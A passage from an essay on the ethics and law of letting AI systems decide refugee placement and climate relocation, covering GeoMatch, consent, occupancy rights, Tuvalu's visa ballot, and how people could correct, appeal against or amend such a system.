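But governments don't usually move unemployed citizens to towns with better prospects, even when it would save money. The 1951 Refugee Convention also gives refugees who are lawfully in a country the right to choose where to live, subject to the rules for foreigners generally in the same circumstances. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German policy for people with subsidiary protection, a status similar to refugee status. Germany couldn't tell them where to live merely to share out welfare costs unless it did the same to other foreigners, but it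 could if they found integration harder than those other foreigners did. The 585 francs would therefore be a weak legal reason in the EU, while B's better chance of a job might be a good one.

Refugees can rarely vote in national elections, so a parliament that sets *v* answers to the people who pay for refugees' support but not to the refugees being placed. Under the all-subjected principle, refugees have a strong claim to a say in setting *v*, but they have almost no way to exercise it.

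It seems better to let governments set each town's capacity, and to let refugees choose among the remaining places after receiving the predictions as advice. An adviser would tell B that its chance of work is 0.7 in X and 0.3 in Z. B might change its mind, and if it didn't, it would have accepted the risk itself. In the example, this would reduce expected employment by at most 0.3 jobs. If two families want the same place, predicted employment might be a reasonable way to decide who gets it.

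### Mixing wishes and job chances

Researchers have proposed several ways to use both preferences and predictions. The 2018 paper suggested a weighted average, which works much like the bonus *v*.

Another method sets a minimum for total employment and lets families choose in turn, as long as officials can still place the rest without falling below it. With a minimum of 1.2, all three families get their first choice. With 1.3, only one does, and the order decides which. If A chooses first, it gets Y and B gets X. If B chooses first, it gets Z and A gets X. Family C can't get X, its first choice, in any order. A small change in the minimum can therefore take away two families' first choices, so officials would need to publish both the minimum and how they set the order.

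A third group of methods uses families' ranked lists and gives certain families priority in certain places. Each family applies to its favourite place, which provisionally accepts the families with the highest priority. The others apply to their next choice. Some versions are *strategy-proof*, meaning no family can gain by submitting a false list. Differences in family size complicate this because a family of six may take up the room that two families of three could have used.

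*Priority Blockers* (2026) studies such methods with data on 329 refugee families and 20 American localities. The families' preferences had to be simulated, so the study can compare the methods but can't establish how satisfied real families would be. Asking refugees what they want would help fill that gap fairly cheaply, whereas better mathematics won't.

### Fairness between groups

Maximising total employment can make some people worse off than the lottery would. A lottery gives family C an average chance of about 0.37, and GeoMatch gives it 0.3. The same can happen to whole groups. Freund, Lykouris and colleagues found in *Group Fairness in Dynamic Refugee Assignment* (2023) that the effects of such algorithms varied widely by country of origin, age and education.

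One remedy is to require that nobody does worse than under the lottery. This is impossible in the example, because B would need X, and A and C would both need Y. The rule is easier to satisfy if it applies to the average member of a large group, but then somebody has to decide which groups to protect. If the rule protects nationalities, an older woman may still lose out to a younger man from the same country.

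*Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a different standard, which requires software to treat similar families similarly. It studies the "price of fairness", meaning the welfare lost by meeting the standard, with survey data on 3,674 refugee families in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. The loss depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure includes language but not disability, the software may treat a family that needs a wheelchair-accessible flat the same as one that doesn't.

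The Swiss results are mildly reassuring. Among cases placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4% of those with a GeoMatch recommendation had no work in three years, compared with 39.0% of the others. So the gains didn't go only to people who would have found jobs anyway. Bansak and colleagues add that a refugee who didn't know their own circumstances would have reason to prefer the job prospects under GeoMatch, which is Rawls's test again. But we can't tell from the trial which individuals did worse. And people who took Rawls's test seriously would also want to know whether they could live near a sister or practise their religion, and GeoMatch's objective includes neither.

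Switzerland's quotas protect a different group, the cantons. Each takes its share of every large nationality, so no canton can complain that it has received all the people who struggle to find work. But the quotas also make it harder for refugees to find work, because they limit how often GeoMatch can place people where they already speak the local language. In earlier Swiss research, such placements more than doubled refugees' employment over the first five years.

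### Deciding where people live and deciding who gets in

All of these tools place people whom someone else has agreed to admit or protect. American agencies such as HIAS have no influence over which refugees the government clears. When the United States suspended most refugee admissions in January 2025, better placement software could not help the people kept out. Wrongly refusing someone asylum may lead to their death, a graver harm than the unemployment that may result from a bad placement.

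The British government used an algorithm much closer to the admission decision. From 2015, the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to grade visa applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Officials still made each decision, but they examined red applications more closely. Closer checks lead to more refusals, and those refusals could then give later applicants from the same country a worse grade. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the legal group Foxglove. The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a judge ruled, without accepting that it was unlawful.

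Predictions made for placement could also influence admission. In the table of job chances, family C does poorly in every town, so an official who wanted to admit only two families could use the same table to leave C out. The people who decide on entry should therefore not see a placement system's predictions.

When EU countries take in asylum seekers from one another, deciding where someone already in the EU will live also means deciding whom the receiving country will admit. According to the International Rescue Committee (2026), the new rules let states express "reasonable preferences" about the people they receive, although they should put vulnerable people first. If governments asked for people with good job prospects, software like GeoMatch could easily rank the candidates.

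The EU's AI Act concentrates on entry and legal status. The migration tools it lists as high-risk include those that assess the risk a traveller poses, help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, work like lie detectors, or identify people. Developers of high-risk tools must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and allow a person to oversee and override the system. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a tool, and assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them. For migration uses, they now start on 2 December 2027.

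A tool like the British one would fall under these duties if an EU country used it. It is less clear that GeoMatch would, because the Act's migration list doesn't include choosing a town for somebody who already has protection. GeoMatch could still be covered if regulators decided that it controls access to essential public services, which the Act lists separately. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the question could soon matter in the Netherlands. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* describes plans for a randomised trial of GeoMatch with the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers.

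## Relocating communities: consent, the right to stay and who is protected

Refugee placement tools deal with people who have already left home. An AI governing climate risk would also have to decide who leaves, because money spent defending one coast can't be spent on another. *Planned relocation* is the organised, permanent move of a whole community out of a place at risk. The alternative is to defend the place with sea walls, pumps or raised land.

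### The village and the resort

Suppose rising water threatens a fishing village and a resort town, each with 400 residents, and a sea wall for either costs $20 million. Property is worth $6 million in the village and $60 million in the town. An AI that builds a wall only where the property behind it is worth more than the wall will protect the town and move the village.

That rule leaves out the cost of moving people. The villagers would need new houses, lose income while they settled in, and lose things that have no market price. If all this comes to *c* dollars per person, leaving the village undefended costs $6 million + 400*c*, which is more than the wall costs if *c* is above $35,000.

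Other instructions to the AI would also change the result:

| Instruction | Village | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Build a wall if it saves property worth more than the wall | Moves | Gets a wall |
| The same, with equity weights at η = 1 | Gets a wall | Gets a wall |
| Keep as many people at home as possible, with money for one wall | Tie | Tie |
| Never move people if a wall can protect them at reasonable cost | Gets a wall | Gets a wall |

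The equity weights are based on an assumed annual consumption of $5,000 for villagers and $50,000 for both the townspeople and the taxpayers who fund the walls. A dollar lost in the village then counts ten times as much, so its property counts as $60 million, the same as the town's. If there is money for only one wall, the village gets it at any η above 1. But the weights help the village only if someone richer pays. If the villagers had to fund their own wall, its cost would also count ten times as much.

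Counting people produces a tie because each wall keeps 400 people at home for $50,000 per person. A programmer who broke the tie by property value would give the wall to the town. A right to stay would require both walls, so the AI would have to cut $20 million from other spending.

### Who gets walls and who gets buyouts

Governments often follow something close to the property rule. The political philosopher Anna Stilz (2024), in *Climate Displacement and Territorial Justice*, reports that standard cost-benefit analyses favour defending dense areas with expensive property and moving people out of cheaper ones, where racial minorities and working-class families often live. Some live there because earlier governments drove Native Americans off their land, or because lenders refused mortgages in black neighbourhoods. Low property values therefore partly reflect past discrimination, and an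 AI that counted only property would continue the pattern even if it had no data on race.

There is better evidence on *buyouts*, in which a government buys a flood-prone house and returns the land to open space. In a 2019 paper in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach and colleagues analysed more than 40,000 American buyouts. Richer and more populous counties were more likely to run buyout programmes, but within those counties the buyouts clustered in socially vulnerable areas. This pattern is consistent with officials moving the poor and protecting the rich, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the sellers had volunteered and some poor families may have welcomed an offer that a poorer county wouldn't have made.

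Stilz wants relocation programmes to move different social groups at comparable rates, so that rich white owners of second homes leave the coast as often as poor minorities do. But groups don't all face the same danger. If one group lives on low ground and another on a cliff, equal rates would mean leaving some people at risk or moving others for no reason. The state could avoid both by spending much more to protect the low ground, which she recommends even where property values wouldn't justify it.

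### Occupancy rights

Stilz bases the right to stay on *occupancy rights*. People with these rights may live permanently in a place and use it, and may demand that others neither move them nor wreck their lives there. Others must also help maintain the conditions that let residents plan such lives, provided the burden isn't unreasonable. People build their work, friendships and religion around particular places, so anyone who can uproot them at will has power over all of these.

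Occupancy rights do not depend on ownership, so tenants, children and homeless people have them even if they own nothing. In the resort, the right belongs to the people whose lives are there, and the value of the hotels does not strengthen their claim.

The right also doesn't rule out every forced move. A state may demolish a block of flats for a road if the tenants can move a few streets away and keep their jobs, friends and church. It may force a move that destroys the life people have built only if it has an overriding public purpose, has no other way to achieve that purpose, and restores as much as possible of what they lose.

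On this view, the village should get its wall even if relocation would be cheaper. Stilz considers the cost unreasonable only if the wall would use up scarce resources without making the village habitable for the long term, or if paying for it would stop other people from leading decent lives where they are. An AI could estimate how many years the wall would last, but people would have to decide how many years count as long term.

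The legal philosopher Matthew Lister denies that people have such a claim. His example is the Yupik of Alaska, whose traditional life is becoming harder as ice and permafrost melt. In his view, society owes them a range of good lives to choose from but not the continuation of any particular one, since ordinary social change also makes some ways of life impossible. Stilz replies that climate change isn't ordinary social change, since policymakers have known since 1990 what high emissions would do, and that nobody's interest in wasteful energy use is as weighty as the Yupik's interest in keeping the lives they have.

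Stilz's reply works well against high emitters, but less well against a poor state that did little to warm the planet and has to choose between a protective wall and a hospital. She therefore wants a mandatory international tax to pay for protection, with each state's share based on its past emissions, its wealth or both.

Other critics accept occupancy rights but find them too narrow. *Occupancy rights* (2020) objects that such rights mainly serve settled groups and people who move predictably, which would disadvantage herders whose routes change with the rain. Heyward (2020) also proposes a right against "nonspatial removal", since people can lose the life they had in a place without leaving it. If the village's wall saved the houses but cut the fishermen off from the beach where they land their boats, an AI that counted only displaced people would record the wall as a complete success.

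Activists also mean different things by a right to stay. *Articulating and Claiming the Right to Stay* (2024) describes claims ranging from protection against eviction to demands that governments change the policies that drive people out. Protection against eviction would stop the AI from clearing the village by force, but it wouldn't require anyone to build the villagers a wall.

### Can anything replace a homeland?

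Sometimes no wall will work. Even then, paying the villagers $6 million for their property would leave out most of what they had lost.

In *Migration, Climate Change, and Voluntariness*, Christine Straehle imagines that a threatened community receives land as good as its own, with rivers just as full of fish. She argues that its members would still suffer three harms: each person would lose a tie to the place, the community would lose its tie to it, and both would lose their connection to its history.

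Better land can still reduce the harm, particularly if people can move there together. Stilz discusses Shishmaref, an Inupiat village in Alaska whose residents voted in 2016 to move to the mainland because houses were sliding into the sea. Moving them into flats in the town of Nome would be cheaper. But they hunt seals, walrus and caribou and govern themselves as a tribe, and they could do little of this if officials dispersed them around the town. She thinks the international community should pay the extra cost of a site where they can continue to do both.

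Draper and McKinnon's *The Ethics of Climate-Induced Community Displacement and Resettlement* classifies relocation programmes as a form of adaptation, so governments should compare them with walls and other defences before choosing. Jamie Draper's later book, *Climate Displacement*, separates community relocation from labour migration, refugee movement, displacement within a country and the loss of a state's territory. These differences are a good reason not to give an AI one compensation formula for everybody. A farmer who moves to a city in his own country may mostly need work and housing, whereas Tuvaluans could also lose the territory of their state.

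*Climate Change and Territorial Sovereignty*, a paper by Draper listed at the University of Oslo, treats freedom from other people's arbitrary interference as part of self-determination, according to its abstract. By that standard, land that a host government could take back whenever it liked would be poor compensation. Stilz would give relocated peoples self-government inside another state but not a new state, because creating one would disrupt too many other people's lives. That may satisfy Shishmaref, which is already part of the United States, but Tuvaluans would give up their independence as a country.

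The people already living at the new site have claims too. Kiribati, another low-lying Pacific state, has bought land in Fiji that its people might one day use. Some Fijians worry about the arrival of up to 100,000 people in an area with eroding soil, where the law reserves fishing rights for indigenous Fijians. Fijians did little to cause climate change either. Stilz counts the burden on host communities as another reason to help people stay where they are, because rich countries can pay for a sea wall but can't bear the crowding in the hosts' place.

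### Consent when the alternative is flooding

Suppose the AI has already spent the money on the resort, so the villagers can vote only to move or to stay and be flooded. If they vote 360 to 40 to move, the AI might record this as a preference for living elsewhere, even though they had no option to stay safely.

Straehle argues that a choice is voluntary only if people make it without coercion, with adequate information and from a range of viable options. Herders in Mauritania who leave may do so voluntarily, because they can still move their animals along protected corridors. People whose island will become uninhabitable cannot leave voluntarily, even if that is decades away, because it is hard to invest in a place, or in relationships there, when you know you will eventually have to leave.

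She applies this to the Carteret Islands of Papua New Guinea, where the local organisation Tulele Peisa looked for land and gave islanders the information it had. She thinks their decision would still be involuntary, however open the process. Landowners on the larger island of Bougainville were reluctant to part with land, and at most ten households had moved there by the time of the account she quotes. Earlier predictions that the islands would already have disappeared were wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about asking people to leave because of a forecast.

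Consent can still matter when the options are bad. A patient with gangrene may have no real alternative to losing a foot, but a surgeon who amputates without asking still wrongs him. If he agrees, the surgeon may operate, but his consent doesn't excuse whoever caused the wound. Similarly, a vote to leave a flooding village could authorise the move without cancelling the villagers' claims against high emitters. Stilz also holds that people keep their occupancy rights if they leave because others failed in their duties.

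A government that could have afforded a protective wall but didn't build one has a weaker claim that villagers consented to move than a government that couldn't afford it, because it withheld the alternative. Before an AI treated a vote to move as consent, its operators would have to offer the villagers the wall and the move at the same time. Where no wall can work, the villagers can still decide when and where they go, and who goes with them.

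Stilz would require a majority vote of the community before any planned relocation. She would also give the community a grant to spend on the move as it chose, and smaller payments to households that preferred to go elsewhere. But the state wouldn't have to keep providing full services to people who stayed in a dangerous place. If a village voted 240 to 160 to leave, the 160 could keep their houses but lose their school, so the majority's decision would leave them hardly any choice about whether to go.

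### Isle de Jean Charles

A dispute in Louisiana has centred on who belongs to the community. Isle de Jean Charles, home to a Native American community, has shrunk from more than 22,000 acres to 320, according to the Louisiana Office of Community Development's *Isle de Jean Charles Resettlement*, and the only road to it regularly floods. The tribe, now called the Jean Charles Choctaw Nation, spent years designing a resettlement that would reunite its scattered members. In 2016 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) awarded Louisiana $48.3 million for the project.

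The state bought a site 40 miles away and named it The New Isle. The Center for Public Integrity reported that 37 eligible households were to receive new homes there. Some former residents could get building rights on empty lots if they lived in areas hit by Hurricane Isaac in 2012. The Jean Charles Choctaw Nation (2026) says state officials turned a plan to reunite the tribe into a "top-down relocation of Island residents" and cut tribal leaders out of the decisions.

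Pat Forbes, the head of the state office, acknowledged problems but defended the outcome. He said it would have been the same even if the state had known earlier who lived on the island.

On 21 December 2023 the tribe filed EarthRights International's *Complaint Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2023), which asked HUD to investigate the state for discrimination. In July 2025 the state handed the project to a regional planning commission. The Jean Charles Choctaw Nation withdrew its complaint in January 2026. It said that it stood by the allegations but that HUD had lost much of its capacity to enforce civil rights. The allegations remain unproven, but the withdrawal is not evidence against them.

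The state and the tribe disagreed about whom the project was for. This was probably a bigger problem than money, since the grant came to about $1.3 million for each of the 37 households, although it also had to cover land and infrastructure. An AI that identified the community by current addresses would have sided with the state, because erosion and storms had already driven many members away. Stilz would give the vote on relocation to residents of the affected area, which would also exclude the members who had left. Where earlier damage has scattered a people, its own membership list seems a better guide than residence.

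### Fiji's villages and guidelines

Fiji moved its first village, Vunidogoloa on the island of Vanua Levu, in early 2014. About 150 people moved two kilometres inland to land their community already held by custom, so they avoided the land problems that held back the Carteret Islanders. By December 2019 two more communities had moved, according to SPREP, the Pacific countries' environmental organisation, and the government expected many others to follow.

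The villagers had agreed to move, but Forced Migration Review reports that women later said nobody had consulted them and they had to accept the men's decision. The finished houses had no kitchens. An AI that measured success by the number of families in safe houses would have missed both problems, and so would one that checked only whether the village had consented.

The government wrote its rules after that first move. Fiji's Ministry of Economy's *Planned Relocation Guidelines* (2018) came out of community consultations and regional meetings in 2017 and 2018. Global Protection Cluster (2022) describes an adviser's proposal to combine international law and Fijian legislation with the customary law that governs village life. This helped ground the rules in Fijian values, but customary decisions can leave out women, as the missing kitchens suggest.

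The Government of Fiji's *Standard Operating Procedures for Planned Relocation* (2023) now requires "all-inclusive" participation. The relocation of another village, Narikoso, began before the guidelines and had similar problems at first, though communication later improved, according to *Forced Migration Review*. This improvement doesn't show that the guidelines worked, because officials may have learned from experience.

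### A ballot for Tuvaluans

Australia and Tuvalu have let individuals decide whether to move. Under the Falepili Union, a treaty they signed in 2023, up to 280 Tuvaluans a year can move to Australia, and a computer draws the names at random. NDTV's *Over 80% Of Citizens From This Pacific Nation Want To Move* reports 8,750 registrations for the first ballot in 2025, including family members, in a country of about 10,000 people. If each visa covers one person, there is roughly one place for every 31 people registered.

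By April 2026 more than 100 Tuvaluans had moved to Australia under the Falepili pathway, according to PINA's *Tuvaluans get second shot at Australia visa under Falepili pathway* (2026). A second ballot was open from 1 May to 1 June. Tuvalu also received 100 places in Australia's general visa ballot for the Pacific, and Devpolicy Blog's *PEV performance augurs well for this year's ballot* (2026) puts the country's total at 380 places a year. Over ten years, that would be enough for more than a third of the present population.

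The high number of visa registrations doesn't show that most Tuvaluans want to leave for good. The visa lets people live in Australia temporarily, and registering costs only A$25. Tuvalu's government told the International Court of Justice that its priority was for people to stay in Tuvalu, and that the treaty "first and foremost" commits both countries to helping them do so.

*The Falepili Union, Climate Change, and Self-Determination* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that the treaty gives individuals a way to reach safety but does little for Tuvaluans' collective right to govern themselves. The ballot is much easier to defend than an order to move, because nobody has to give up a home. But if the islands became uninhabitable, Tuvaluans migrating separately, 280 a year, would end up scattered across Australian cities with no territory to govern.

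### Lottery or prediction

Australia selects Tuvaluans for Falepili Mobility Pathway visas by ballot, and the Australian High Commission's *The Falepili Mobility Pathway visa ballot reopens for Tuvaluans* (2026) says everyone who registers has an equal chance. Applicants must be adult citizens with family roots in Tuvalu. Devpolicy Blog's *The first Falepili Union visa ballot* (2025) adds that there is no upper age limit, that disabled people are not barred and that applicants don't need a job offer. Australia could instead have used software like GeoMatch to choose the Tuvaluans most likely to find work.

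The ballot treats people as having equal claims, whatever their skills. The English philosopher John Broome has argued that a lottery is fair when people have equal claims and there isn't enough for everyone, because each person at least gets a chance. Software that selects by predicted success treats people equally only if they have equal prospects. It might never select a 60-year-old fisherman with a weak heart, even if he lived on the lowest ground in Tuvalu.

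The ballot treats applicants equally, but the winners may not be equally able to move. The Australian Government's *What is the Falepili Mobility Pathway?* says that winners must pay for their own flights, health checks and housing. A family without savings may therefore have to decline a place, even though the visa application costs A$200, compared with NZ$1,280 for the equivalent stage of New Zealand's scheme. Paying winners' travel costs would reduce this inequality without changing the ballot.

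Selecting migrants by their job prospects can have benefits. Migrants who find work quickly can send money home, which Stilz notes can help the families and villages left behind to adapt. Voters in the host country may also accept more migrants if most of them find jobs.

The people most likely to succeed abroad are often the people their island most needs. Suppose 5,600 people, including 60 nurses and doctors, apply for 280 places. A lottery would take about three of the 60 each year. Software that ranked applicants by their chance of employment might take all 60 in the first year, and clinics could then close long before the sea reached them. The old, the poor and people caring for relatives, who are already the least able to migrate, would be left with fewer services and fewer neighbours.

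Neither method accounts for who is in most danger. A ballot could give extra tickets to people from the lowest islets, though someone would have to decide how many. Predictions would also be unreliable at first, because about a hundred arrivals are far too few to train a separate model for each Australian town.

For those who stay, protection at home matters more than how visa recipients are chosen. Stilz supports visas for people from places that climate change is degrading, but only alongside money for adaptation, because without it people would leave for lack of any real option to stay. With that money, a lottery seems the better way to ration visas. An algorithm could still advise the winners on where they are likely to find work.

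### What the law requires

No treaty gives people a general right to move to another country because of climate change. The leading case, Teitiota v New Zealand, concerns whether a state may send someone back. Ioane Teitiota moved from Kiribati to New Zealand in 2007 and later applied for protection. He said rising seas had contaminated the drinking water, destroyed crops and led to deadly fights over land. New Zealand's courts rejected his claim, and the government deported him in September 2015.

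In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020), a majority found that New Zealand had not violated Ioane Teitiota's right to life by deporting him to Kiribati. The majority accepted that rising seas were likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable. But Teitiota had never been in a land dispute, growing food was difficult rather than impossible, and he hadn't shown that the rationed water supply was inadequate or unsafe. In 2016 he had estimated that Kiribati had 10 to 15 years left, which the majority thought left time for protective measures or relocation. That period ends between 2026 and 2031.

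Two members dissented. Vasilka Sancin argued that New Zealand had not properly checked whether his children would have safe water, because "potable" water can still contain microbes that make children ill.

The decision could still help later applicants. The UN Human Rights Committee held that the effects of climate change could make it unlawful to send people back, and that life in a sinking country might become incompatible with human dignity before the land was submerged. It also required authorities to assess each person's risk individually. An AI that knew only the average flood risk on an atoll could not do that, because risk also depends on a household's circumstances, such as whether it has a rainwater tank or a sick baby.

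On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice endorsed this approach in its advisory opinion on climate change. Jane McAdam, a refugee lawyer, explains in UNSW's *How the ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change addresses displacement* (2025) that states may not return people if there are substantial grounds for believing they face a real risk of irreparable harm to their right to life. This protects people who have already reached another country, but it does not entitle those still on the atoll to a visa.

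The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) also holds that if a state loses one of the elements of statehood, such as its territory, this "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". McAdam reads this as confirming that such a state would continue to exist. The words "not necessarily" are a little weaker, but they give Tuvalu a strong argument against being removed from the list of countries with a say.

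States also have a duty to cooperate on the effects of sea-level rise. Portugal had argued that this might include letting displaced people settle in other countries, but the judges did not specify any such duty. Advisory opinions aren't binding, though courts and governments take them seriously. A climate-governing AI that followed current law would have to avoid returning people to mortal danger, but current law doesn't specify whether it should build the village's wall.

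### What a machine could decide

How much of a relocation an AI could decide depends on why relocation needs justifying in the first place:

| View | What a machine could decide | What people would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits are what matter | Which places get walls | The price of losing a home, and the equity weights |
| People have occupancy rights | Whether a place still meets safety standards that its residents have set | The standards, what cost is reasonable, and whether to move |
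| Peoples have a right to self-determination | Which possible sites have enough water and land | Who belongs to the people, where they go and how they govern themselves |
| A move needs voluntary consent | What each option would probably involve | Whether to leave, with a viable way to stay |
| Nobody may return a person to mortal danger | The general risk in each place | Each person's claim |

Stilz would have each community set its standards in advance, for example a maximum number of deaths or injuries, and would require the government to show that it can't meet them without moving people. An AI could do much of the monitoring. If the village had decided to consider leaving once seawater had entered its wells three times in five years, the AI could report when that happened and ask for a vote.

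Sudden emergencies leave no time for a vote. The UN's Guiding Principles on Internal Displacement allow authorities to evacuate people when their safety or health requires it, and an AI delegate could reasonably order an evacuation hours before a storm surge. But it shouldn't be able to decide afterwards that nobody may go home. Without a date for return, a temporary evacuation could become a permanent relocation that the villagers never agreed to.

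## Who can correct, appeal against or change the system

Suppose a fair process gave the climate-governing AI an objective that included a right to stay, like the one the fishing village wanted. The AI would still make mistakes, and people born later would disagree with parts of the objective. Its legitimacy would depend on what the people living under it could do about those mistakes and disagreements.

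Correcting, appealing against and changing the system would require three separate powers. *Correction* fixes an error in one case, *appeal* challenges a rule that the AI applies to many cases, and *amendment* changes the AI's objective.

| Power | Example | Who could hold it in a worldwide system |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The AI's records leave out 90 of the village's tenants | A local office that can inspect the village and suspend the decision |
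| Appeal | The AI counts only property owners as residents, which its mandate doesn't allow | An independent tribunal open to individuals and communities as well as states |
| Amendment | The AI followed its mandate, but the villagers think η should be 2 instead of 1 | The states or assembly that adopted the objective, with a part for the people it affects |

Correcting individual errors is no substitute for being able to appeal against the rule that causes them. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives the example of Australia's "Robodebt" software, which averaged welfare recipients' income to decide who had been overpaid and sent out thousands of debt notices. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while she was out of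 work and entitled to benefits. If an official cancelled her debt, the rule would still produce false debts for others. A class action against the government brought the rule to light.

No existing court could hear such appeals for the whole world. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee can hear complaints from individuals, such as Teitiota's, but it can't enforce its views.

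Recent American litigation gives some idea of what a tribunal would need. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 17 health and environmental organisations sued, followed by 24 states, ten cities and five counties. Sixteen groups also asked the EPA to reconsider. The challengers could go both to the agency and to a court that the agency doesn't control.

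The repeal of the US greenhouse gas endangerment finding took effect on 20 April, before the court had heard the case against it, according to ECNS's *U.S. states contest Environmental Protection Agency's rollback of greenhouse gas endangerment finding* (2026). If an AI moved villagers before their appeal was heard, they could win and have nowhere to return to. Suspending every decision during an appeal would be no better, because any coal company could then delay an emissions limit by appealing. A tribunal would have to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from going ahead, and give most weight to harm that can't be undone.

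### What makes an independent central bank acceptable

The best-known delegate with a mandate is the independent central bank, which sets interest rates to meet parliament's inflation target. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) asks when a democracy may hand power to such a body. Although he was a deputy governor of the Bank of England, he thinks unelected officials now hold too much power.

He justifies the arrangement by *credible commitment* rather than expertise, since experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. A minister who promises low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, and firms that expect this will raise their prices in advance. Officials who don't face voters, and whose reputations depend on meeting the target, can make a promise that firms believe.

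Because politicians struggle to keep promises in almost every field, Tucker adds further conditions. The public must broadly agree on the purpose, and the body must not make big choices about distribution or basic values. After public debate, the legislature must set a clear goal that outsiders can monitor. The body must then publish the principles it will follow and give the legislature enough information to judge whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement.

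Tucker also wants a committee to decide by vote, partly because published disagreement helps the public debate. This is harder to transfer to an AI than it looks. People can see from a five-to-four vote that a decision was close, but they can't see that from an AI's single answer, so its operators would have to publish how close the rejected policies came to being chosen.

Tucker also wants the goal to be specific enough that politicians can't change policy by changing the staff. The US financial markets regulator must protect investors, keep markets fair and help businesses raise capital. He noted in 2018 that its new head planned to put more emphasis on the third. If an AI's mandate listed low warming, cheap energy and few displaced people without weighting them, its operators could similarly change the balance by retraining the system and releasing a software update, without amending the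 mandate.

### How far the comparison carries

In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker contrasts environmental policy with financial stability. He observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation, while support for environmental policy is "fractured". Assigning weights to an AI's goals could settle conflicts between them in advance, but people disagree about the weights at least as much as about the goals.

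The unequal losses are a bigger obstacle, although central banks cause them too. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, a household with a variable-rate mortgage of $300,000 pays about $3,000 more a year. But the parliament that set the inflation target can also cut that household's taxes, and its members can vote against politicians who refuse. No world treasury exists to compensate a miner who loses her job because of a worldwide emissions limit. An AI that decided how much her job was worth would be making the kind of choice that Tucker reserves for elected politicians.

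The legislature's override has no worldwide equivalent either. If states could amend the objective only by consensus, as at the climate conferences, one government could block a change that all the others wanted. Monitoring is also slower, because statisticians publish inflation every month, but it may take decades to find out whether a climate policy held warming below its limit. States could set a goal for yearly emissions instead, but they couldn't tell from emissions figures who bore the cost.

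Tucker's conditions do fit a much smaller job. Suppose states agreed that the world would emit 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide next year, and agreed on each country's share. An AI could run the market in emissions permits and check countries' reports against satellite data. The goal would be measurable, and governments would have a real commitment problem, since each would be tempted to ease its own limit before an election. The states would already have settled the distribution, so the AI would be carrying out a climate policy rather than governing climate risk.

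Even then, it would need a court above it. Tucker wants judges to examine a body's decisions more closely where basic rights are at stake. By that standard, a tribunal could accept the timing of permit sales unless it was unreasonable, but would have to examine the facts itself before anyone moved a village.

### What the governed are entitled to know

An appeal is of little use to people who can't find out which rule the AI applied. Lazar argues that those who govern through algorithms owe explanations to the people they govern. In his view, power must serve good ends, follow proper procedures and belong to someone with a right to it. If people can't tell whether those standards are met, they can't hold anyone to them or withdraw their authorisation. So those in power must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to check that they meet the standards.

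Lazar imagines a town that lets secret software appoint 100 litter wardens at random and keeps no record. When a warden orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, neither the warden nor the passer-by can establish that the warden has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town failed to confer it. A harbour master whom an AI ordered to close her port would likewise be unable to establish the AI's authority, unless she could trace the order to a valid mandate.

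She wouldn't need to understand the mathematics inside the model. Lazar asks for information about procedure, such as the rule, the data, the people responsible and who authorised them. He also wants to know whether a small change in the data would have reversed the decision. If the resort outscored the village for a sea wall by 1%, and the property survey could be wrong by 5%, the villagers would have a good reason to ask for a correction.

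He thinks officials owe these explanations primarily to the whole political community, not only to the person affected. This matters for appeals because each of 50 villages might receive a plausible explanation of its own move, and only somebody who could compare all 50 would notice that all the explanations were poor.

One objection is that results matter more than explanations, since most patients would choose a medicine that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that trials can show whether the medicine works, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. A worldwide climate policy has no control group, and the operators' interests may differ sharply from the villagers'. The objection is stronger for a flood barrier because engineers can test its performance, so its software could reasonably be harder to understand than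 the system that decides which towns get barriers.

Lazar's argument is harder to apply to the world than to a country. He wants a record that leads from each decision back to the people who authorised it. With an AI set up by treaty, the record would lead back to governments, including unelected ones. Explaining the AI's decisions would reveal where the people's authorisation was missing, but wouldn't provide it.

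### Commitment against revision

If people can withdraw an AI's authority at any time, it can't offer the credible commitment that was the reason for delegating to it. Suppose a steelmaker could spend an extra $300 million on a clean furnace that would save it $30 million a year in carbon charges for 20 years. If the charges are certain to last, the furnace saves $600 million and the steelmaker should buy it. If each year, including the first, brings a 10% chance that voters abolish the charges for good, the expected savings fall to about $237 million, even before discounting. The steelmaker therefore keeps its old furnace, and emissions stay high even if voters never abolish the charges.

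The case for allowing revision is that the AI's first objective will contain mistakes, perhaps a poor forecast of growth or an overlooked harm, and that most of the people living under it in 2080 will have had no part in choosing it. Tucker counts making policy by trial and error among the values of democracy. Commitment to a bad value of η would lead to steady investment in the wrong things.

Part of the conflict disappears if the powers to correct, appeal against and change the system work at different speeds. Correcting the village's population figure within a week gives the steelmaker no reason to worry, but changing the carbon charge every week would. However, making an objective hard to amend protects the people who originally liked it. The United States has recently provided an example of the opposite extreme, an objective that is very easy to amend.

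### The American price of a tonne of carbon

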